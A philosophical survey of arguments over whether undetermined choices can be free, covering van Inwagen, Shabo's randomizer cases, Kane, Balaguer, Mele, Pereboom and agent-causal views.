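### Promising to do what is undetermined

In the same article, van Inwagen offered a separate argument for P3, based on what we can promise. Alfred Mele discusses it in *Can Libertarians Make Promises?* (2010). Van Inwagen imagines that he knows something damaging about a friend and that there are exactly two possible futures, one in which he tells the press and one in which he keeps silent. He also knows, perhaps because God has told him, that the objective probability is 0.43 that he will tell and 0.57 that he will keep silent.

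Suppose the friend asks him to promise to keep silent. Van Inwagen thinks he could not sincerely do so, because he knows how likely he is to tell. Yet if he believed he was able to keep silent, he should be in a position to promise it. So it seems he can't believe he is able to keep silent, even though there is a better than even chance that he will.

The argument assumes that anyone who believes they are able to do something is in a position to promise it. This is doubtful, because a promise also invites someone to rely on you. A smoker may believe she is able to get through the week without a cigarette, but if she has failed about as often as she has succeeded, she would be rash to promise it. Conversely, a man who knew he was about to lose the power to speak or write could be certain he would not tell the press, but keeping silent would not be up to him. Whether we can promise something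 seems to depend more on how reliably we will do it than on whether we are free to do it.

If van Inwagen's probability of keeping silent were 0.99, few people would think he had to refuse to make the promise, although his choice would still be undetermined. P3 makes no exception for high probabilities, so a case with a probability of 0.57 cannot establish it. Making a promise also gives a person a new reason to keep silent, which could raise the probability. Van Inwagen could reply that 0.57 already takes the promise into account, but then the problem would be that he is not very trustworthy.

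Mele finds van Inwagen's way of motivating the argument problematic, but thinks a related challenge is interesting. Libertarians who know they are free should be able to explain how they can sincerely promise to do something if they expect to do it freely and therefore believe it is not yet determined. Mele identifies three possible answers and develops one. Van Inwagen returned to the subject in *A Promising Argument* (2011) and, according to *A New Role for Rollbacks*, conceded that his original argument had severe problems.

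## Can an undetermined choice be told apart from one made by a randomizer in the brain?

Shabo tries to make van Inwagen's replays harder to dismiss by adding a device that randomizes what happens in the brain. He calls the result the Assimilation Argument.

### Clara and the two devices

Clara is standing in front of a machine called the Randomizer. If she turns its key, either a red or a white light will come on. Each has an objective probability of 0.5, and the past and the laws of nature don't determine which it will be. Turning the key also commits her to a bet in which she doubles a large stake if the light is red and loses it if the light is white. Clara can leave the key alone, so it is up to her whether any light comes on, but nobody would say the colour is up to her.

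Clara doesn't know that the scientists who built the machine also put a device in her head a month earlier, during a root canal. Just before she decides, the remote-controlled device, called the Mini-randomizer, scrambles the signals in the parts of her brain that she deliberates with, then gives them a small jolt. This leaves her equally likely to turn the key or not, whatever the odds would otherwise have been. The device uses indeterminacy in Clara's own brain, which must be there anyway if her ordinary choices are free by libertarian standards.

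The Mini-randomizer is a test version that works only half the time. When it fails, Clara deliberates as usual, and her deliberation doesn't determine her choice. By coincidence, she is then equally likely to turn the key or leave it, just as she is when the device works. That gives four outcomes, each with a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

| Outcome | Mini-randomizer | Clara | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
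| O1 | Fails | Turns the key | 0.25 |
| O2 | Fails | Leaves the key alone | 0.25 |
| O3 | Works | Turns the key | 0.25 |
| O4 | Works | Leaves the key alone | 0.25 |

Shabo makes O1 and O3 as similar as he can. In both, Clara's brain is in a state that could lead to an intention either to turn the key or to leave it alone. In O3 the device has produced this state, but the intention that follows is just like the one in O1, and a second later it makes her turn the key in the same way. The choice also makes as much sense to her, since she has the same reasons for betting in mind. But in O3 she doesn't base her choice on those reasons as she does in O1.

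Now suppose we replay the scene 1,632 times, starting just before the scientists press their button. We would see each outcome about 408 times. Nothing about Clara before her choice would distinguish O1 from O2, and the only clear difference between O1 and O3 would be the effects of the device. Shabo expects this to shake our confidence that Clara's choice in O1 is up to her, and to do so more than the original replays did, because we would see ordinary choices alongside randomized ones, varying in the same way.

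### From the light to the choice

The argument itself doesn't depend on counting replays. Suppose that Clara turns the key and the red light comes on.

1. Once Clara has turned the key, it is not up to her that the light is red.
2. If the Mini-randomizer has worked, her choosing to turn the key is no more up to her than the red light is.
3. So in O3, it is not up to Clara that she chooses to turn the key.
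4. If this is not up to her in O3, it is not up to her in O1 either.
5. So in O1, it is not up to Clara that she chooses to turn the key.

Nothing about Clara or her bet is special, so Shabo extends the conclusion to every choice with an objective probability below 1. He thinks it also holds when the odds aren't equal. If the scientists set the Randomizer to show red nine times in ten, the colour still wouldn't be up to Clara.

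Shabo leaves the words "chance" and "luck" out of these steps because Ekstrom objects that van Inwagen's argument works only if "chance" changes its meaning halfway through. Van Woudenberg (2020), in *On Freedom's Mystery*, tries four meanings of the word and makes much the same objection. Neither objection affects Shabo's argument, which compares cases and doesn't need to classify any of them as chance.

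Van Inwagen has also tried to do without the word. Van Woudenberg quotes his example of Jane, who is torn between confessing a lie and keeping silent while a pulse of current in her brain approaches a fork. If the pulse goes left she will confess, and if it goes right she won't. Nothing determines which way it goes. Van Inwagen finds it very hard to see how this could be up to Jane, since she cannot steer the pulse. But the example leads us to imagine Jane as separate from what happens in her brain. If the pulse is part of her deciding, she may not need to steer it from outside. Shabo's argument is better in this respect, because it compares one decision with another.

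### A mystery, not an impossibility

Shabo concludes only that undetermined choices *are not* free, not that they *cannot* be, and he recommends this weaker claim to van Inwagen. Even with the red light, we know that the colour isn't up to Clara partly because a randomizing machine produced it, and we couldn't have known this from its probability of 0.5. If undetermined choices are likewise unfree partly because of how people happen to decide, a libertarian can't refute Shabo just by describing a conceivable being whose undetermined choices are free.

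He also limits the claim to choices that don't get their freedom from an earlier free act. For example, if someone freely decides to shoot a person and succeeds, we may say they freely shot the person, even though there was a chance they would miss.

If determinism also excludes free will, the weaker claim implies that nobody has free will. Van Inwagen resists this conclusion, which is why he calls free will a mystery. In "The Powers of Rational Beings", a chapter of his *Metaphysics*, van Inwagen (2009) gives a moral reason to believe in free will, pointing out that if you should not have done something, you must have been able to do something else. But van Woudenberg reports that after almost thirty years of thinking about where the case against free will goes wrong, van Inwagen called himself "absolutely clueless".

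Van Inwagen calls free will a mystery, meaning that no philosopher has so far understood it at all. A blog post, *Excerpt from Peter Van Inwagen, “Author’s Preface to the French Translation”* (2024), reproduces his explanation, which leaves open whether free will is beyond human understanding. He says the same of conscious experience.

It can be reasonable to reject an argument before finding out what is wrong with it. People knew that a fast runner can overtake a tortoise long before anyone could explain the mistake in Zeno's argument to the contrary, because they could watch it happen. But nobody can observe that a choice was up to the person who made it in the sense libertarians intend, so a sceptic can find the same arguments convincing and conclude that free will does not exist, rather than that it is mysterious.

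### What changes when the device fails

Libertarians who want to remove the mystery have to reject one of the steps. Rejecting step 2 is unattractive, because it would mean denying that anyone could randomize what happens in a brain. Most of the dispute is therefore about step 4. Libertarians can point out that in O1, unlike in O3, no device interferes, Clara makes up her own mind, and she acts on her reasons for taking the bet.

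Shabo accepts all of this but doesn't think it gives Clara power over which choice she makes. Without the device, she is free from one kind of interference. Perhaps she makes up her mind only in O1, but we can still ask whether it is up to her *how* she makes it up and which of her two sets of reasons prevails.

Shabo also considers a dilemma about whether Clara performs an act of choosing in O3. If she doesn't, O3 differs from O1, where she clearly acts, and this casts doubt on step 4. If she does, O3 differs from the red light, which is nobody's act, and this casts doubt on step 2. Shabo replies that a person can act without having any power over which act she performs. He is right about that. When Ayer's kleptomaniac steals, the theft is his act, although he would have stolen no matter what he had resolved to do. So showing that Clara acts is not enough to show that her choice is up to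 her.

Shabo's description of the device implies a further difference. The Mini-randomizer makes the odds even no matter what Clara thinks of the bet, whereas the odds depend on what she thinks of it when the device fails. If she learned that the light was certain to be white, she would almost certainly leave the key alone without the device, but with it working she would lose her stake half the time.

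Shabo asks us to leave aside the influence of Clara's reasons on the odds. The colour is not up to someone who has only set the Randomizer's odds, and he wants to know whether Clara's choice is up to her, given its probability. This is a fair question for libertarians, who need Clara to settle which choice she makes as well as how likely it is. But that influence is a large part of what we ordinarily mean by control. If a choice can be more or less up to someone, Clara's choice in O1 is more up to her than her choice in O3, even if it is not up to her enough to be free.

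A libertarian could instead accept Shabo's conclusion and say that people can act freely without this power. Shabo replies that if Clara could have acted differently but which thing she did wasn't up to her, she would have a good excuse for whatever she did. Even if Shabo is wrong about this, a libertarian who takes this position gives up the idea that free will is the power to settle what one does.

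### Franklin's reply

A later article, *Free will and mystery* (Shabo 2013), presents the argument as a challenge to explain how agents can settle which of two possible futures becomes the actual one. It uses a series of cases. In the first, a particle in a remote part of the universe swerves one way or the other, with even odds. In the second, scientists detect a particle like this and send a signal to a receiver in Alice's brain, which makes her lie or tell the truth depending on how the particle swerved. In the third, they shrink the whole apparatus and put it in her brain. In the fourth, a device randomizes particles in her own neural pathways. In the last, there is no device, and Alice decides to tell the truth after deliberating in the ordinary way, though she was equally likely to lie.

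Franklin argues that when a device produces Alice's "choice", the states that cause it are not really her beliefs and desires, so she doesn't act at all. Since free will requires action, the ordinary case differs from the randomized ones in a way that matters to free will. Franklin thinks this difference is enough to defeat the argument, even if it doesn't explain how the ordinary choice is up to Alice. Shabo thinks it isn't enough, because the only relevant difference would be one that gives Alice the power to settle what she does.

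Part of the disagreement between Shabo and Franklin is about who has to prove what. If Shabo is arguing that the ordinary choice is not up to Alice because it resembles the randomized ones, Franklin only needs to find a difference that makes the comparison unreliable. But if Shabo is asking how the choice could be up to her, Franklin doesn't answer him by pointing out that difference. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that an undetermined choice is merely a random event, but libertarians still need to explain how such a choice could be up to the person who makes it.

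Franklin says that Alice settles what she does by making one decision when she was able to make either. Shabo answers with a device that removes either Alice's reasons for lying or her reasons for telling the truth, with even odds. The remaining reasons are unopposed and determine her choice. If her reasons for lying are removed, she tells the truth for reasons of her own, and she may be wholeheartedly glad that she did. But it wasn't up to her which reasons remained, so it wasn't up to her whether she told the truth.

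This is a better example than the Mini-randomizer, because Alice plainly acts for her own reasons. Both choices were also possible until the device operated. But the device closes one option before Alice herself chooses. Shabo sees this difference and doubts that a change in timing could give her the power to settle anything. Franklin could reply that the cases differ in more than timing, because the device rules out lying in one, while Alice rules it out in the other by deciding to tell the truth.

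Helen Steward and Maria Alvarez have a more direct argument. As Shabo reports in *Agency without Avoidability*, they hold that behaviour is an action only if the agent has the power to avoid it. If so, anyone who grants that Clara acts in O1 must also grant that she could have refrained. But if the kleptomaniac couldn't have avoided stealing, their view implies that he doesn't act when he steals, which is hard to believe. A critic could also refuse to grant that Clara acts in O1.

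Placing the indeterminism earlier doesn't seem to help. In Lemos's *Haji and the Indeterministic Weightings Model of Libertarian Free Will*, how the agent weights her reasons is undetermined, and her choice typically results from those weights. Scientists could in principle build a device that randomized the weights, and Shabo could ask how Clara's own weighting differs from the device's.

### Does a free choice need a further fact?

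Shabo (2018), in *The Two-Stage Luck Objection*, asks libertarians whether a free choice involves anything more than probabilities and reasons. He imagines Christine deciding whether to make a bet that would betray people who rely on her to act in their interests. She has a 0.55 probability of betting and a 0.45 probability of declining, and she bets. Her beliefs and desires have already had their effect by producing those probabilities. If nothing more explains why she bet, Shabo calls her choice a "truly random outcome", even though she made it for reasons.

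One possible reply is to add a further fact, that Christine controlled which choice she made. Shabo thinks libertarians can't add this fact if they can appeal only to her mental states. (He sets aside those who say that Christine herself, as distinct from her states, causes the choice.) The other reply, which he attributes to Franklin and Mark Balaguer, is that no further fact is needed. On this view, a free choice is just an undetermined choice that someone makes for her reasons, when she could have chosen otherwise for other reasons. Runyan, in *Events, agents, and settling whether and how one intervenes*, describes a common complaint about such views, that the agent "disappears" and nobody is left to settle what is chosen.

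The second reply has some merit. If Christine's choice is up to her only because she controlled something else, we can ask whether that was up to her too, and so on. Nothing is up to anybody unless something can be up to a person without depending on her control over something else. A libertarian may reasonably say that Christine's choice is up to her in this way. But Alice's case with the disabled reasons is a reason for caution, because a person can act on her own reasons without settling what she does.

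Shabo answers the second reply with an argument about blame. Christine believes she ought to decline. Shabo argues that we can blame her directly for betting only if it was reasonable to expect this belief to guide her choice. But by the time she chooses, the belief has already had all the influence it can have, by helping to give declining its probability of 0.45. If she had declined, the belief would have been one of the causes, but only because things turned out that way. She couldn't ensure that the right reason prevailed, so she isn't to blame for betting. Shabo accepts that she would be responsible for the choice if she had made it freely, so he concludes that she didn't make it freely.

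Libertarians could object to the word "means". People don't need a means of performing their most basic actions, and Christine may make her belief prevail just by deciding to act on it. Compatibilists also seem unable to use the argument, because it applies to determined choices too. If the past and the laws of nature had determined that Christine would bet, her belief could not have led her to decline from exactly that state of mind either, and she would have the same excuse.

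### A compatibilist account of "up to her"

Shabo assumes for the sake of argument that free will requires indeterminism, since his challenge is to libertarians. A compatibilist can understand "up to her" differently. On a simple account that van Inwagen describes and rejects, a future is open to someone if it would happen were she to choose it. Leaving the key alone is open to Clara in O1, because if she had chosen to leave it alone, she would have, and the same is true in O3. This account would let a compatibilist reject step 2, since choosing a white light would not have made the light white. But it would also make what Clara does in O3 up to her, because it depends only on whether her choice takes effect and not on how she came to make it.

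A compatibilist who thinks that free choices respond to reasons can reject step 4 instead. Clara's choice responds to what she knows about the bet only if the device fails. This is a principled difference between O1 and O3 that doesn't require her choice to be fixed in advance. According to Shabo, Alfred Mele and John Martin Fischer are among those who want moral responsibility to hold whether or not determinism is true.

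A libertarian can't simply adopt this answer, because if responding to reasons is enough to make a choice up to Clara, a determined choice can be up to her too. The libertarian has to say that she also needs more than one open option. This is consistent, since open options can be necessary for a choice to be up to her without being sufficient. In O3 Clara has open options, but her reasons do not guide her choice. In a determined choice her reasons may guide her, but she has only one open option. According to the libertarian, in O1 she has open options and her reasons guide her choice. But her reasons in O1 leave her equally likely to bet or not, so it is not obvious how they could guide her to one choice rather than the other.

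## Can a decision be undetermined and still under the agent's control?

Event-causal libertarians think that Clara's reasons can guide her choice through events, such as her wanting the money, that cause it without determining it, much as Anscombe's radioactive material caused the bomb to explode. Their view doesn't require a soul or a special kind of causation. But they have to explain how a person controls a choice that her reasons might not have produced.

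Robert Kane developed the best-known theory of this kind. He thinks only some free acts have to be undetermined. Kane's *Free Will: New Perspectives on an Ancient Problem* discusses Martin Luther, who is supposed to have said, when he broke with the Church of Rome, that he could do no other. Kane accepts that this may have been literally true, but thinks Luther could still have acted freely if his character had been formed partly by earlier choices that he could have made differently. Kane calls these earlier choices self-forming actions, and they are the acts that have to be undetermined.

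### The businesswoman's two efforts

The main example in Kane's *Libertarianism* (2009) is a businesswoman who sees an assault in an alley on her way to an important meeting. She feels morally obliged to stop and get help, but she is also ambitious and feels that she can't miss the meeting.

Kane thinks the woman is making two efforts at once, one to choose to help and the other to choose to go on. Her moral reasons support the first and her ambition supports the second. He imagines that each effort takes place in its own network of nerve cells, and that she chooses when one of the networks reaches a certain level of activity.

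The networks are connected, so her wish to be at the meeting hinders her effort to choose to help, and her wish to help hinders her effort to go on. Kane suggests that this conflict stirs up chaos in her brain, which lets tiny undetermined events in her nerve cells affect the result, so neither effort is certain to succeed.

Whichever effort succeeds, she will have done something she was trying to do, for reasons she accepts as her own. Whether she stops to help or goes on to the meeting, she won't feel that it happened by accident.

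Kane needs this last step because he doesn't think indeterminism and open options are enough for free will. Suppose a man means to order coffee without cream, but an undetermined event in his brain makes him press the wrong button. He could have done otherwise, yet his slip is not an exercise of free will. Kane also imagines a world in which God fixes everyone's purposes in advance, but chance sometimes makes their actions go wrong. People there can often do otherwise, but only by mistake, whereas the businesswoman can choose either option on purpose.

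### The husband and the glass table

Kane argues that when the woman's effort to help succeeds, she deserves the credit, even though it might have failed by chance. He compares her to a husband who is arguing with his wife and swings his arm down on her favourite glass table top, intending to break it. Undetermined events in the nerves of his arm affect how hard he hits it, so until the last moment the glass might or might not break. If it does break, he can't plausibly tell his wife that chance was responsible and he wasn't.

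Kane also imagines three assassins, each of whom kills a prime minister. Undetermined wavering in the arm limited the first assassin's chance of succeeding to 50 per cent and the second's to 80 per cent, while the third was certain to succeed. The first had less control over the result than the third, but he is just as guilty.

Kane is right that the husband and the assassins are responsible, but they had already decided what to do, and chance affected only whether they succeeded. The husband is responsible for the broken glass largely because he was trying to break it and was not also trying to leave it whole. The woman is trying to do both things, so we can't single out one of them as what she was trying to do, as we can with the husband.

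Suppose a girl pushes two toy cars down a narrow track, wanting each to win. The cars keep bumping into each other, so it is undetermined which will win. Whichever car wins, she pushed it, wanted it to win and is pleased with the result, but she didn't settle which one won.

Kane could object that the cars race after the girl has let go, whereas the woman's effort continues until she chooses. He insists that the indeterminism is a feature of the effort itself, so there is no moment at which her effort stops and chance takes over. This difference is real, but it may not be enough to give the woman control over which choice she makes. If the girl ran alongside and pushed both cars equally hard to the finish, which one got there first still wouldn't be up to her.

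Kane also denies that the indeterminism causes the woman's choice. A vaccination makes a disease less likely, so if a vaccinated person catches the disease anyway, the virus caused it, not the vaccination. Similarly, the interference in the woman's brain makes each effort less likely to succeed, so when one succeeds, her reasons and effort cause the choice. This is a good answer to the objection that chance made the choice instead of her, but it doesn't explain why one effort succeeded rather than the other.

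A critic might say that the result depends on undetermined nerve cells, which she doesn't control. Kane agrees, but points out that the husband doesn't control his individual nerve cells either, and that nobody does, even when raising an arm. People control larger processes, which usually produce what the person intends even if a few cells behave unpredictably.

### Does she really make two efforts?

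According to Campbell, the two efforts are among the main targets of Kane's critics. One complaint is that people don't notice themselves making two efforts. Kane replies that people notice only that they are trying to decide and feel pulled each way. The rest may happen without their awareness, just as the brain processes several kinds of information at once when we recognize a face. But if the woman is unaware of the two processes, it is less clear that they are *her* efforts.

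Critics also object that it is irrational to try to do two incompatible things. Kane accepts that it usually is, for instance when someone is trying to open a jammed door. But the woman is undecided and cares about both sets of reasons, so she wants each choice to have a real chance. This is a reasonable defence of wanting both options, but it is harder to see why she would have to *try* to choose both rather than simply consider them and choose one.

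Franklin, who defended event-causal libertarianism against several versions of the luck objection in 2011, thinks Kane puts the indeterminism in the wrong place. If the woman's effort is itself an action, then on Kane's account she does her best and has to wait to see what comes of it. Franklin puts the indeterminism earlier, between her reasons and her first action. It is undetermined whether she will make an effort to help, but if she does, the effort can guarantee that she chooses to help.

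This allows Franklin to resist many of the examples that critics use. Van Inwagen, for instance, imagined a device with a button that turns on either a red or a green light, where the colour is undetermined. Someone who has to press the button has no choice about the colour. But the light is the result of an action, so the example doesn't show that people have no choice about undetermined actions themselves. Shabo's Mini-randomizer is harder to dismiss in this way, because it operates before Clara chooses.

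### Deciding while torn

Balaguer's *Libertarianism* (2023) does not rely on the two efforts. In what he calls a torn decision, someone has reasons for more than one option, feels torn about which is best, and decides while still feeling torn. Ralph, for example, feels torn between chocolate and apple pie, and orders chocolate without resolving the conflict. Taking one of ten identical tins of soup off a shelf doesn't count, because nobody feels torn about that.

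Kane's self-forming actions are undetermined by definition. Balaguer instead defines torn decisions by how they feel, so we know from experience that we make them, probably several times a day. Whether any of them are undetermined is a scientific question, and Balaguer doesn't think anyone has a good argument that people have the freedom he describes. Kane relies on two conflicting efforts to explain how the indeterminism arises, but Balaguer requires only that the choice itself be undetermined.

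Suppose Ralph is choosing between chocolate and apple, each with a probability of about 0.5, and nothing except his conscious reasons and thoughts significantly influences which he picks. It may still be determined that he will choose now and that he will pick one of these two. Balaguer argues that if Ralph picks chocolate, he controls the choice because he makes it consciously and on purpose, it comes from his own reasons, and nothing makes him choose chocolate.

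The indeterminism rules out influences that would destroy Ralph's control, such as an unconscious compulsion that makes him choose chocolate while he thinks he is deciding freely, but it doesn't produce that control. If such an influence only shifted the odds to 0.8 and 0.2, Ralph would have only part of this freedom.

Balaguer makes a stronger claim than Kane. Kane tries to show that an undetermined choice need not be random in a way that rules out control. Balaguer thinks the right kind of indeterminacy guarantees that a torn decision is not random in this sense, which is the opposite of what the randomness objection claims.

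One objection is that quantum events in Ralph's brain, not Ralph, settled the matter. Balaguer replies that if a decision is an event in the brain, the quantum events that settle it are parts of the decision and don't come before it. This would also answer van Inwagen's worry about Jane, who cannot steer the pulse of current in her brain. But the reply shows only that nothing other than Ralph settled which pie he ordered. It doesn't show that Ralph settled it, since a lottery draw is also free of outside influence and nobody settles its result. To distinguish Ralph's choice from the draw, Balaguer has to rely on the choice being conscious, which it would also be if something had determined it.

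### Same past, different choice

Alfred Mele's version of the luck objection leaves aside how the choice comes about. Suppose the businesswoman stops to help. If her choice was undetermined, there is another possible world with the same laws of nature and exactly the same past, in which she goes on to her meeting. Everything about her is the same in both worlds until she chooses, including her character, her reasons and how hard she tries. The argument then runs as follows:

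1. Nothing about the woman before she chooses accounts for the difference between the two choices.
2. If nothing accounts for the difference, the difference is just a matter of luck.
3. If the difference is just luck, each choice is partly a matter of luck.
4. A choice that is partly a matter of luck in this way is not free.

Mele considers it just luck that she chose to help in one world and to go on in the other. He doesn't claim that either choice on its own is just luck. In both worlds she chooses for reasons that help to explain what she does.

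The two efforts Kane describes can't supply the missing difference, because the woman makes both of them in both worlds. Kane replies that "luck" can mean several things. If the husband "got lucky", he succeeded although he might have failed, and he is still responsible. The woman also succeeds in something she was trying to do, whichever way she chooses. This counts against step 4 if luck means only success that wasn't guaranteed. But Mele's argument is about why one effort succeeded rather than the other, and the husband made only one effort.

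Kane accepts that such choices are somewhat arbitrary, since the woman has no conclusive reason for either option. He compares her to a novelist who hasn't yet developed the heroine's character enough to know how she will act in a crisis. The novelist decides, and the decision helps make the heroine who she is. The comparison describes well how people sometimes form their characters, but it assumes that the woman makes her decision as a novelist does, which Mele's argument gives us reason to doubt.

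Franklin has a stronger reply. He points out that Mele counts something as luck for an agent if nothing accounts for it and it affects how the agent's life goes. This makes step 2 close to true by definition, but step 4 then needs a separate defence. We ordinarily think luck threatens freedom because it involves a lack of control, and the absence of a contrastive explanation doesn't show that the agent lacks control.

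Other critics object that the woman can't *ensure* that she will help. Franklin replies that to ensure this, she would first have to do something that guaranteed she would choose to help. If this earlier act has to be free as well, she would need to ensure it by a still earlier one, and so on without end. Nobody has been acting forever, so nobody could meet this demand, even in a deterministic world. If the earlier act needn't be free, it is hard to see why it would make her choice any freer.

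Neither reply shows that she controls her choice, but Franklin has shown that comparing the two worlds isn't enough to establish the luck objection. Critics must also explain why something before the choice has to account for the difference between the worlds, since libertarians think she makes that difference by choosing.

Kearns and Mele point out that Mele presented the difficulty as a problem for libertarians to solve, not as a refutation of libertarianism, and then offered a solution of his own. In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), he suggests that people partly shape the odds of their later choices. If the businesswoman has often put her career ahead of other people, she has helped make it likely that she will do so again. A small child has no such history, but it takes much less to be slightly responsible for grabbing a toy than to be fully responsible for ignoring an assault.

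This is a plausible account of how responsibility could grow from small beginnings. But the woman's earlier choices affect only how likely she is to help. They don't settle whether she will, just as setting the odds of Shabo's Randomizer doesn't settle the colour of the light. The child's first free choice also raises Mele's original problem, though with less at stake.

### Who settles it?

Derk Pereboom, a sceptic about free will, thinks there is a deeper problem than luck. In *Responsibility, Agency, and the Disappearing Agent Objection*, he asks what settles which choice occurs. Suppose the businesswoman's moral and selfish motives are equally strong. According to event-causal libertarians, only events cause anything, and the events that could cause her choice leave both options equally likely. These events therefore don't settle which choice she makes, and on this view nothing else could.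 So she doesn't settle it either, and she lacks the control that moral responsibility requires. Pereboom says the agent "disappears" just when we expect her to settle the matter. He thinks the problem also arises when the motives are unequal, as long as the choice remains open.

*A New Role for Rollbacks* gives a reason to expect this difficulty. The woman's reasons and efforts are states she is in at particular times before she chooses, and if the choice is undetermined, nothing about those times determines what she chooses.

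Balaguer answers that Ralph's conscious choice of chocolate is itself the event that settles which pie he orders. Pereboom objects that a choice doesn't cause itself. If controlling something means causing it, as event-causal libertarians usually hold, then a choice settling its own occurrence can't be an exercise of control.

Balaguer (2014), in *Replies to McKenna, Pereboom, and Kane*, responds by distinguishing two kinds of control. The first requires Ralph himself to cause the choice. The second requires only that he choose consciously and purposefully, and that nothing outside his reasons and thoughts significantly influence the choice. Balaguer needs the second kind only to be worth having, and he doesn't insist that it is the only real kind of control, or even the one philosophers have traditionally wanted. He thinks which kind deserves the name "control" is a question about words.

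It is a good idea to describe Ralph's situation without arguing about a word, but part of the dispute is not verbal. If the businesswoman ignores the assault, we want to know whether she deserves blame, and we can't find out by defining a kind of blame that goes with the second kind of control. Balaguer's account would also be less interesting if it left out the power to settle what one does, since that is what people wanted from free will.

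Mele has a different reply. As Pereboom reports it, a basketball player called Sam sinks free throws, which his beliefs and intentions can't do. Likewise, people, rather than events, make decisions, so an event-causal libertarian can say that Sam decides. Pereboom accepts this way of speaking, but argues that according to the theory it is true only because some events caused others. If those events leave the choice open, calling it Sam's decision doesn't answer the objection. Mele also criticizes the objection in *On Pereboom’s Disappearing Agent Argument* (2017) and again in *On a Disappearing Agent Argument* (2024), which focuses on the notion of settling.

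The objection is weakest in its notion of settling. Pereboom says that an agent settles which action occurs if she determines which one occurs and makes the difference to it. He considers it sufficient for this that her reasons cause the action and that the absence of those reasons would not have caused it. The businesswoman seems to meet this condition, since her moral reasons caused her to help and their absence would not have caused her to do so. Pereboom could also require that her reasons make it certain which action occurs, but then the objection would be true by definition, because no event-causal libertarian could say that someone settles an undetermined choice.

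Franklin answers that nothing is missing. On an event-causal theory, the woman controls her choice when her reasons cause it in the right way, and she doesn't have to do anything further to make them cause it. In *The Limits of Event-Causal Libertarianism* (2018), Franklin also argues that Pereboom's objection fails, but then asks whether events can do everything we expect of an agent.

If Franklin is right, the woman controls her choice in the same way a determined person does, since reasons cause a determined person's choices too. This helps answer the charge that she has less control, but it also makes it harder to see how she could have more.

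### No less control, or more?

Compatibilists would be content with a theory on which indeterminism doesn't reduce an agent's control. Libertarians also have to explain what an agent gains when their decisions are undetermined.

Balaguer imagines someone whose desires always make one choice at least 99.99999 per cent probable. Her choices are undetermined and plainly come from her, but no libertarian would say that this tiny amount of indeterminism gives her free will. The indeterminism doesn't affect how far the choices are hers.

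Suppose two businesswomen are equally torn about whether to stop and help, and both stop. The past and the laws of nature determined the first woman's choice but not the second's.

| | Determined woman | Undetermined woman |
|---|---|---|
| Has good reasons for both options | Yes | Yes |
| Her own reasons cause her choice | Yes | Yes |
| Responds to new information, such as that the victim is only acting | Yes | Yes |
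| Could have chosen differently with exactly the same past | Only in a compatibilist sense | Yes |
| Something before the choice made it inevitable | Yes | No |

Kane admits that indeterminism reduces the second woman's control over each thing she is trying to do. If she had no ambition, nothing would stop her from choosing to help, but she would also have no good reason to choose anything else. He recalls Kant's image of a bird that feels the resistance of the air and imagines it would fly better without any, when it couldn't fly at all. But the woman's good reasons for both options come from the conflict between her motives, and the determined woman has the same conflict. Indeterminism adds only that the second woman could act on either set of reasons given the same past.

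Franklin thinks this addition is valuable because it gives her an opportunity. A pianist locked in a room without a piano still has the ability to play, but no opportunity to use it. In Franklin's view, the determined woman may have the ability to go on to her meeting, but determinism gives her no opportunity to use it. Many compatibilists would reply that she has the opportunity too, since nothing would have stopped her from going on if she had chosen to. Even if Franklin is right, having an opportunity to do something else does not in itself give a person more power to guide what they do.

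Balaguer can point to a different advantage. The determined woman's conscious reasons were evenly balanced, so whatever made her choice inevitable must have included some further factor, perhaps one she knew nothing about. No such factor determines the other woman's choice, which matters to people who don't want their choices determined by something unknown to them. But the absence of that factor doesn't show that she settles the matter herself, and Pereboom suggests that a determined person whose reasons were balanced could use a mental equivalent of throwing dice.

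Pereboom used to argue that event-causal libertarianism only loosens the causal connections in a deterministic world, which can't give anyone more control. He gave up this argument because of an objection by Franklin. Pereboom thinks it possible that people themselves, and not just events in them, cause their choices. If something beyond their control determined them to cause those choices, they would lack the control needed for moral responsibility, but they might have it if nothing did. Loosening the connections would then add control. But this case works because these people already have a power to settle what they do, and indeterminism leaves them free to use it. It doesn't show that indeterminism would give more control to someone whose choices are caused only by events.

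## Does it help to say that the agent, not an event, causes the choice?

Pereboom objected that events which leave a choice open can't settle it, and that event-causal libertarians have nothing else that could. Agent-causal libertarians say the person can settle it. On their view, Alice herself causes her choice to tell the truth, and her causing it is more than one event in her causing another. No earlier event determines the choice, but it still has a cause, so it isn't the uncaused accident that Hume and Hobart thought an undetermined choice must be.

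### Reid and Chisholm

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid held a view of this kind. An ancient author had said that the Roman statesman Cato was good because he could not be otherwise. Reid objected that this was praise for Cato's constitution, which was no more Cato's work than his existence was.

In *Human Freedom and the Self*, Chisholm (1964) defended Reid's view by elimination. His example is one man shooting another. If other events caused every event in the act, the shooter could not have refrained. If nothing caused some essential part of it, the shot happened by chance and nobody was responsible. The remaining possibility is that the shooter himself caused at least one of the events.

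Chisholm borrows an example from Aristotle, in which a man moves a stone with a staff. The staff moves the stone, the man's hand moves the staff, and his muscles and nerves move the hand. But Chisholm says that some event, presumably in the brain, is caused by the man himself and not by another event. Each of us, when we act, is then "a prime mover unmoved", which some people would say only God can be.

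One might object that people don't do anything to their brains, and may not even know they have brains. Chisholm answers that a man who picks up a staff also stirs the air and frees some blades of grass, perhaps without knowing it. He can also make a brain event happen without knowing it, though the brain event causes the staff to move, whereas the stirring of the air is an effect of that movement. Similarly, van Inwagen's Jane might make the pulse in her brain go left just by deciding to confess.

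Chisholm thinks that if a man's desires cause his act, he could no more have done otherwise than a weak dam could have withstood a flood. But this assumes that causes make their effects inevitable. If Anscombe was right to deny that, Chisholm's argument by elimination does not show that we need a special kind of cause. Pereboom's objection to event-causal theories is a better reason to want one.

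### What is left for reasons to do?

If an agent is an unmoved mover, who causes her choices without being caused to make them, her reasons seem to play no part in what she chooses. If Alice's promise doesn't cause her to be honest, it is hard to see what it contributes to her choice, and a choice made without any contribution from her reasons would hardly be better than chance.

O'Connor answers that reasons make some choices more likely without producing them. In his example of the pub, 0.8 is the probability that *he will cause* the intention to join his students. He thinks this power to cause an intention depends on how the microscopic parts of a person's body are arranged, even though it is not the sum of what those parts do.

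Bernáth and Tőzsér argued that Alice's control would leave probabilities nothing to explain. They also doubt that probabilities could influence how she uses her control. Suppose she has a 0.51 probability of telling the truth in each replay. They think we should either expect her to tell the truth every time or have no expectation at all. They accept that far more of the possible sequences contain about 51 per cent truths than contain only truths, but think this matters only if chance selects the sequence.

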